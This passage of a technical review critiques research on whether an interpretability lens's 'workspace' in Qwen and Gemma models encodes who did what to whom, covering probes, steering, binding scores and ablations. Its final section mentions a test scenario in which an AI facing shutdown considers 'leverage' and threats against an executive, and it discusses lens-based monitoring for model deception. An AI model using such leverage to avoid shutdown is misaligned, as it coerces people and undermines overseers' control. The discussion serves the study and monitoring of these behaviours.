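Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is its value at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "spider" direction, for example, is roughly the direction that most raises the "spider" logit on average. The lens reads an activation by scoring it against every direction and listing the highest-scoring tokens.

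The workspace, or J-space, contains every sum of a small number of these directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allowed no more than 25 directions. The workspace accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but some answers depended on it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" components changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

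Other abilities barely depended on the workspace. The team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers. The most extensive ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical or find an answer in a passage. Identifying the agent of a short sentence is more like these last two tasks, which already gave some reason to expect roles to lie mostly outside the workspace.

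Gurnee and colleagues left the question open. They point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related, and they think it plausible that the model represents their roles or relations in a way the lens can't detect.

Dawlah and colleagues used a second lens, which Blank, Bhatia and Nanda introduced in *R-lens* (2026). It calculates the derivatives differently so that fewer errors build up between layers, which gives clearer word lists in early layers. It lists vocabulary words just as the J-lens does, although Dawlah and colleagues describe it as a lens for relations. Agreement between the two lenses is therefore not evidence from a tool designed to find roles.

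### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues extracted the workspace part of an activation by finding the best-matching lens direction, subtracting its contribution, and repeating this up to 16 times, refitting all the weights at each step. The remainder was the part that the lens discards. They then trained role probes on both parts, and on 16 random directions as a control. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence on familiar pairs of people, where chance is 50%.

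| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Part the lens discards | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A probe can recover the roles almost perfectly without the workspace, and the workspace contains no more role information than a few random directions do. It probably does contain some, although Dawlah and colleagues describe its 57% accuracy as chance. The test set has 600 sentence families, so even if each family counted as a single observation, the standard error would be only about 2 percentage points.

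The workspace did worse than the random directions on new pairs of people. At the entity's own token, its accuracy was 51.0% to 52.4%, compared with 57.5% to 71.3% for the random directions. Non-linear probes and different penalties didn't close the gap.

The control isn't perfectly matched, because the 16 random directions are the same for every sentence, whereas the procedure chooses a new set of lens directions for each activation. A closer control would rotate the entire set of lens directions at random and run the same selection procedure on it. The rotation keeps the angles between the directions but removes their connection to words. Gurnee and colleagues used such a rotated set in another experiment.

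The timing of the question may matter more. Dawlah and colleagues put "Who treated someone?" after the sentence, so the activations they read could not reflect the question. Gurnee and colleagues found that a question placed before a text can change what enters the workspace. In one example, a passage led up to an adjective. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens's lists for the passage when they had first asked the model for the next word's part of speech, but not when they had asked only for the next word, although the model still produced an adjective. Roles might also enter the workspace if the role question came first. The decoding results therefore apply to a model that has not yet been asked about roles.

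### Fitting a role direction and choosing its strength

For the steering test, Dawlah and colleagues fitted a direction r for each entity in two ways. One subtracts the entity's average activation as a patient from its average activation as an agent. When the researchers resampled the sentences and refitted these directions at the end of the sentence, their average cosine similarity to the original fit was 0.58 to 0.68, below the 0.8 required for stability.

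The other method was much more stable, at 0.967 or above. It averages the gradient of the answer's log-odds:

r = average of ∂(z_doctor − z_other) / ∂h, rescaled to length 1

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most quickly raises "doctor" relative to the other person's name. The researchers treat it as a role direction because it comes from prompts that ask who did something. But it is also closely related to the difference between the lens directions for the two names, so it could simply make the model more likely to answer "doctor". Neither method restricts the direction to the workspace, so the steering test is a test of the residual stream as a whole.

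The push itself is

h ← h + s × c × r

where s is +1 for a push towards agent and −1 for a push towards patient, and c is its strength. The push is the same whatever the entity's role in the sentence. The researchers doubled c until a push towards agent raised the entity's log-odds by at least 0.5 in sentences where the entity was the patient. This took a strength of 4 in Qwen3.6-27B and 256 in both Gemma models.

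Each control used a push of the same length in a different direction:

- the direction for someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef
- a random direction
- a direction fitted after scrambling the role labels, or the signs of the gradients.

The random direction shows whether any change of that size would have the same effect. The chef's direction is a stricter control because it was fitted by the same method and differs only in the person it represents.

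### The binding score

The binding score measures how pushes change the gap between sentences in which the doctor is the agent and sentences in which the doctor is the patient. Let G₀ be the gap without a push, and G₊ and G₋ the gaps after pushes towards agent and towards patient. The score in the paper simplifies to

binding score = G₀ − (G₊ + G₋) / 2

Dawlah and colleagues reason that a push towards agent should mainly affect sentences in which the doctor is the patient, because in the others the doctor is already the agent. Likewise, a push towards patient should mainly affect sentences in which the doctor is the agent. Each push would then narrow the gap and make the score positive.

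As calculated earlier, the doctor and lawyer family has a natural gap of 10.25 between agent sentences (8.56) and patient sentences (−1.69). The effects of the pushes below are invented. Each pair of numbers gives the log-odds for agent sentences, then patient sentences.

| Invented response | After a push towards agent | After a push towards patient | G₊ | G₋ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentences that need to change do so | 8.56, 1.31 | 4.56, −1.69 | 7.25 | 6.25 | 3.50 |
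| Both kinds of sentence move by 3 | 11.56, 1.31 | 5.56, −4.69 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 0 |
| Agent sentences move by 1, patient sentences by 3 | 9.56, 1.31 | 7.56, −4.69 | 8.25 | 12.25 | 0 |

In the real experiment on Gemma-3-12B, a push towards agent raised the log-odds by 0.94 and a push towards patient lowered them by 0.99. A random push of the same size changed them by only −0.01. Qwen3.6-27B didn't show this two-way effect. In all three models, the binding scores were no higher than those of the controls would lead us to expect:

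| Model | Strength | Score for the entity's direction | Score for an absent person's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | −0.0006 | −0.0046 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 256 | −0.0140 | −0.0308 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 256 | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the directions steer what the model reports about roles but not how it assigns them.

### Why a score of zero is ambiguous

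The following argument is analysis, not a finding of the paper. The last two rows of the invented table show the problem: a push can strongly affect the answers and still score zero. Suppose the log-odds respond linearly, changing by a for each unit of push in agent sentences and by p in patient sentences. Then

G₊ = G₀ + (a − p)c

G₋ = G₀ − (a − p)c

The average of the two is G₀, so the score is zero whatever the values of a and p. A true role direction might shift both kinds of sentence equally. At a strength that raised the log-odds by 10.25, the patient sentences would reach 8.56, where the agent sentences started. The push would have completely replaced "patient" with "agent" in the model's answers, but the score would still be zero.

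The score can detect a role direction only if the response is curved, for example because pushing an agent further towards agent has little effect. If q is the difference in curvature between the agent and patient sentences, it adds qc² to both gaps, and the score becomes −qc². Doubling the strength should then roughly double the change in the answers but quadruple the score. The results for Gemma-3-27B-IT come close to this pattern:

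| Strength | Average size of the change in log-odds | Score for the entity's direction | Score for an absent person's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.0134 | −0.0161 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.0568 | −0.0561 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

Each doubling of the push nearly doubled the change in log-odds. It multiplied the entity's score by 4.2 and then 3.2, and the control's score by 3.5 and then 3.9. The score therefore seems to have measured a slight curvature that even an irrelevant push produces. The results show that these pushes did not have the saturating effect the researchers expected from a binding code, but a role direction with a nearly linear effect would have produced much the same scores.

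The shifts of +0.94 and −0.99 are ambiguous too, because the fitting method looked for a direction that would raise "doctor" over the other name. Asking a second question, "Who was treated?", would help to separate a change of role from a preference for a word. Let D₁ be the effect of the push on the log-odds of "doctor" when the question asks for the agent, and D₂ its effect when the question asks for the patient:

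role effect = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

word preference = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

For Gemma-3-12B, D₁ is about 0.97, the average size of the two shifts. A D₂ of −0.97 would mean that the push changed only the role, while +0.97 would mean that it made the model favour "doctor" whatever the question. This measure works when the response is linear.

### The failed strength check

Dawlah and colleagues also checked their editing method by swapping the lens components of two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse". If the method worked, the model should have become more likely to answer "nurse". The probability of the other name rose by 0.0012 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT, far below the required 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that the steering result could mean either that the direction has nothing to do with binding or that the edit was too weak to affect it.

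Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer about three-quarters of the way up the model, whereas the successful swaps by Gurnee and colleagues changed every token across a band of layers. By that layer, the model may already have copied the doctor's identity to later tokens. Swaps can fail even in more favourable conditions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts such as "France" and "China" in prompts that named one of them, the model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a double-strength swap.

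Errors in the lens may also contribute. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda argues that these errors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit along an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs something else.

As a remedy, Dawlah and colleagues propose calibrating the push against the effect of a full opposite-role patch at the same site. The patch would work at "doctor" in "The lawyer treated the doctor" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", where it is the second noun both times, but not at the first noun of an active-passive pair.

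The remedy would show how strong the push needs to be, but it wouldn't fix the binding score, because a stronger push can still move both kinds of sentence equally. The patch avoids this problem because it makes the doctor a patient in one sentence and an agent in the other, so a successful patch narrows or reverses the gap even if the model responds linearly.

### Removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues used an ablation test that doesn't require a role direction. At one layer and one token, they removed the activation's projection onto its ten most active lens directions. They then asked the role question and a recall question about which participant matched a professional cue. The recall question was meant to detect general damage to the model's memory of the people.

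Let B be the average margin in log-odds by which the model prefers the right answer to the role question, and R the equivalent for recall. The binding-specific deficit is

deficit = (B_before − B_after) / B_before − (R_before − R_after) / R_before

As an invented example, if the role margin fell 30%, from 10 to 7, and the recall margin fell 10%, from 5 to 4.5, the deficit would be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The control was to remove ten random directions instead.

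| Model and token | Role accuracy before and after | Deficit, workspace | Deficit, random directions | Size of workspace edit relative to random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, entity | 79.0%, 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, end of sentence* | 79.0%, 79.2% | 0.000 | −0.007 | 4.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entity* | 88.3%, 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B, end of sentence | 88.3%, 88.3% | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.79 |
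| Gemma-3-27B-IT, entity | 99.0%, 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, end of sentence | 99.0%, 99.1% | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.88 |

*The researchers set this result aside because it failed a precondition.

The result for Gemma-3-27B-IT at the entity token is the strongest sign that the workspace matters for roles. The workspace edit was slightly smaller than the random one, so its size can't explain the damage. The deficit was between 0.275 and 0.299 with three versions of the lens, so the result doesn't depend on one fitted lens. These versions included an R-lens and a matching J-lens, which differ only in how they calculate gradients, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page for a release of such pairs. However, all three versions were tested on the same model and the same kinds of sentence.

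In Qwen3.6-27B, removing the workspace changed the activation about five times as much as removing random directions, but barely damaged binding. Binding evidently didn't depend on those directions at that layer and token. It may still have depended on workspace information at other layers or tokens, which the edit left intact.

Dawlah and colleagues count a positive result in only one of three models, but Gemma-3-12B had a deficit of 0.273, nearly as large as that model's. They set it aside because accuracy on the recall question also fell. The deficit already subtracts the loss in recall, so that loss alone doesn't explain it. A bigger concern is that the random edit produced a deficit of 0.101, so some of the damage probably wasn't specific to the workspace.

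It is also unclear how the researchers applied the precondition. As stated, it requires accuracy on the role and recall questions to be within 2 percentage points of each other before any edit. That shouldn't depend on which token the researchers later edit, yet Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B each pass at one token and fail at the other. For Gemma-3-27B-IT, the paper reports that recall accuracy held at 92.0%. If it was also about 92% before the edit, it was about 7 points below role accuracy, and the main positive result should have failed the precondition too. If it was within 2 points of the 99% role accuracy, the edit lowered recall accuracy by at least 5 points.

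Dawlah and colleagues suggest that the workspace may matter for binding only in larger or instruction-tuned models, since Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions. Gemma-3-12B is smaller and isn't instruction-tuned, so if its deficit is real, the workspace can matter for binding without larger size or instruction tuning.

Even in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the ablation may not have damaged the model's representation of roles. The most active lens directions at "doctor" could include the one for "doctor" itself, and removing it might make the word harder to retrieve as an answer. To avoid this problem in their own ablations, Gurnee and colleagues left out words that the model was about to produce. Dawlah and colleagues describe no such exclusion. The recall question helps address this problem, but it might make the same word easier to retrieve because it includes a cue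 about the person's job.

Accuracy for each type of sentence could help distinguish these explanations. If the edit made "doctor" harder to retrieve, errors should be concentrated in sentences where the doctor is the agent, because the correct answer there is "doctor". If the edit removed the doctor's event role, errors in active and passive sentences should occur mainly when "doctor" comes second, because the role can't be determined from the first noun alone. The overall accuracy of 74% fits either explanation, since it is the average we would get if half the sentences stayed at 99% and the other half fell to 49%.

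### Consequences for monitoring

A plain list of workspace concepts doesn't show who plans to deceive whom. The decoding results suggest that a more sophisticated way of reading the same workspace wouldn't help much, at least at the sites Dawlah and colleagues tested. Their test sentences were about doctors, teachers and drivers, so we don't yet know whether this also holds for a model's own plans.

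A list of concepts can still be useful. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threatening". Those words are a good reason to examine the transcript, but similar words might appear if the model had detected someone else's blackmail attempt. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour and less useful for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient, partly because well-practised behaviour may bypass it.

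Developers could use the word list to flag a text, then read the roles from the full residual stream. Poor transfer to new pairs of people would matter less, because the pair is always the model and the user. Developers could train a probe on that pair and test it on unfamiliar verbs, constructions and conversations. But 98% accuracy, similar to the results on familiar pairs, might not be enough. If the model were the deceiver in one of every 1,000 flagged texts, a probe that was wrong 2% of the time would raise about 20 false alarms for each real case.
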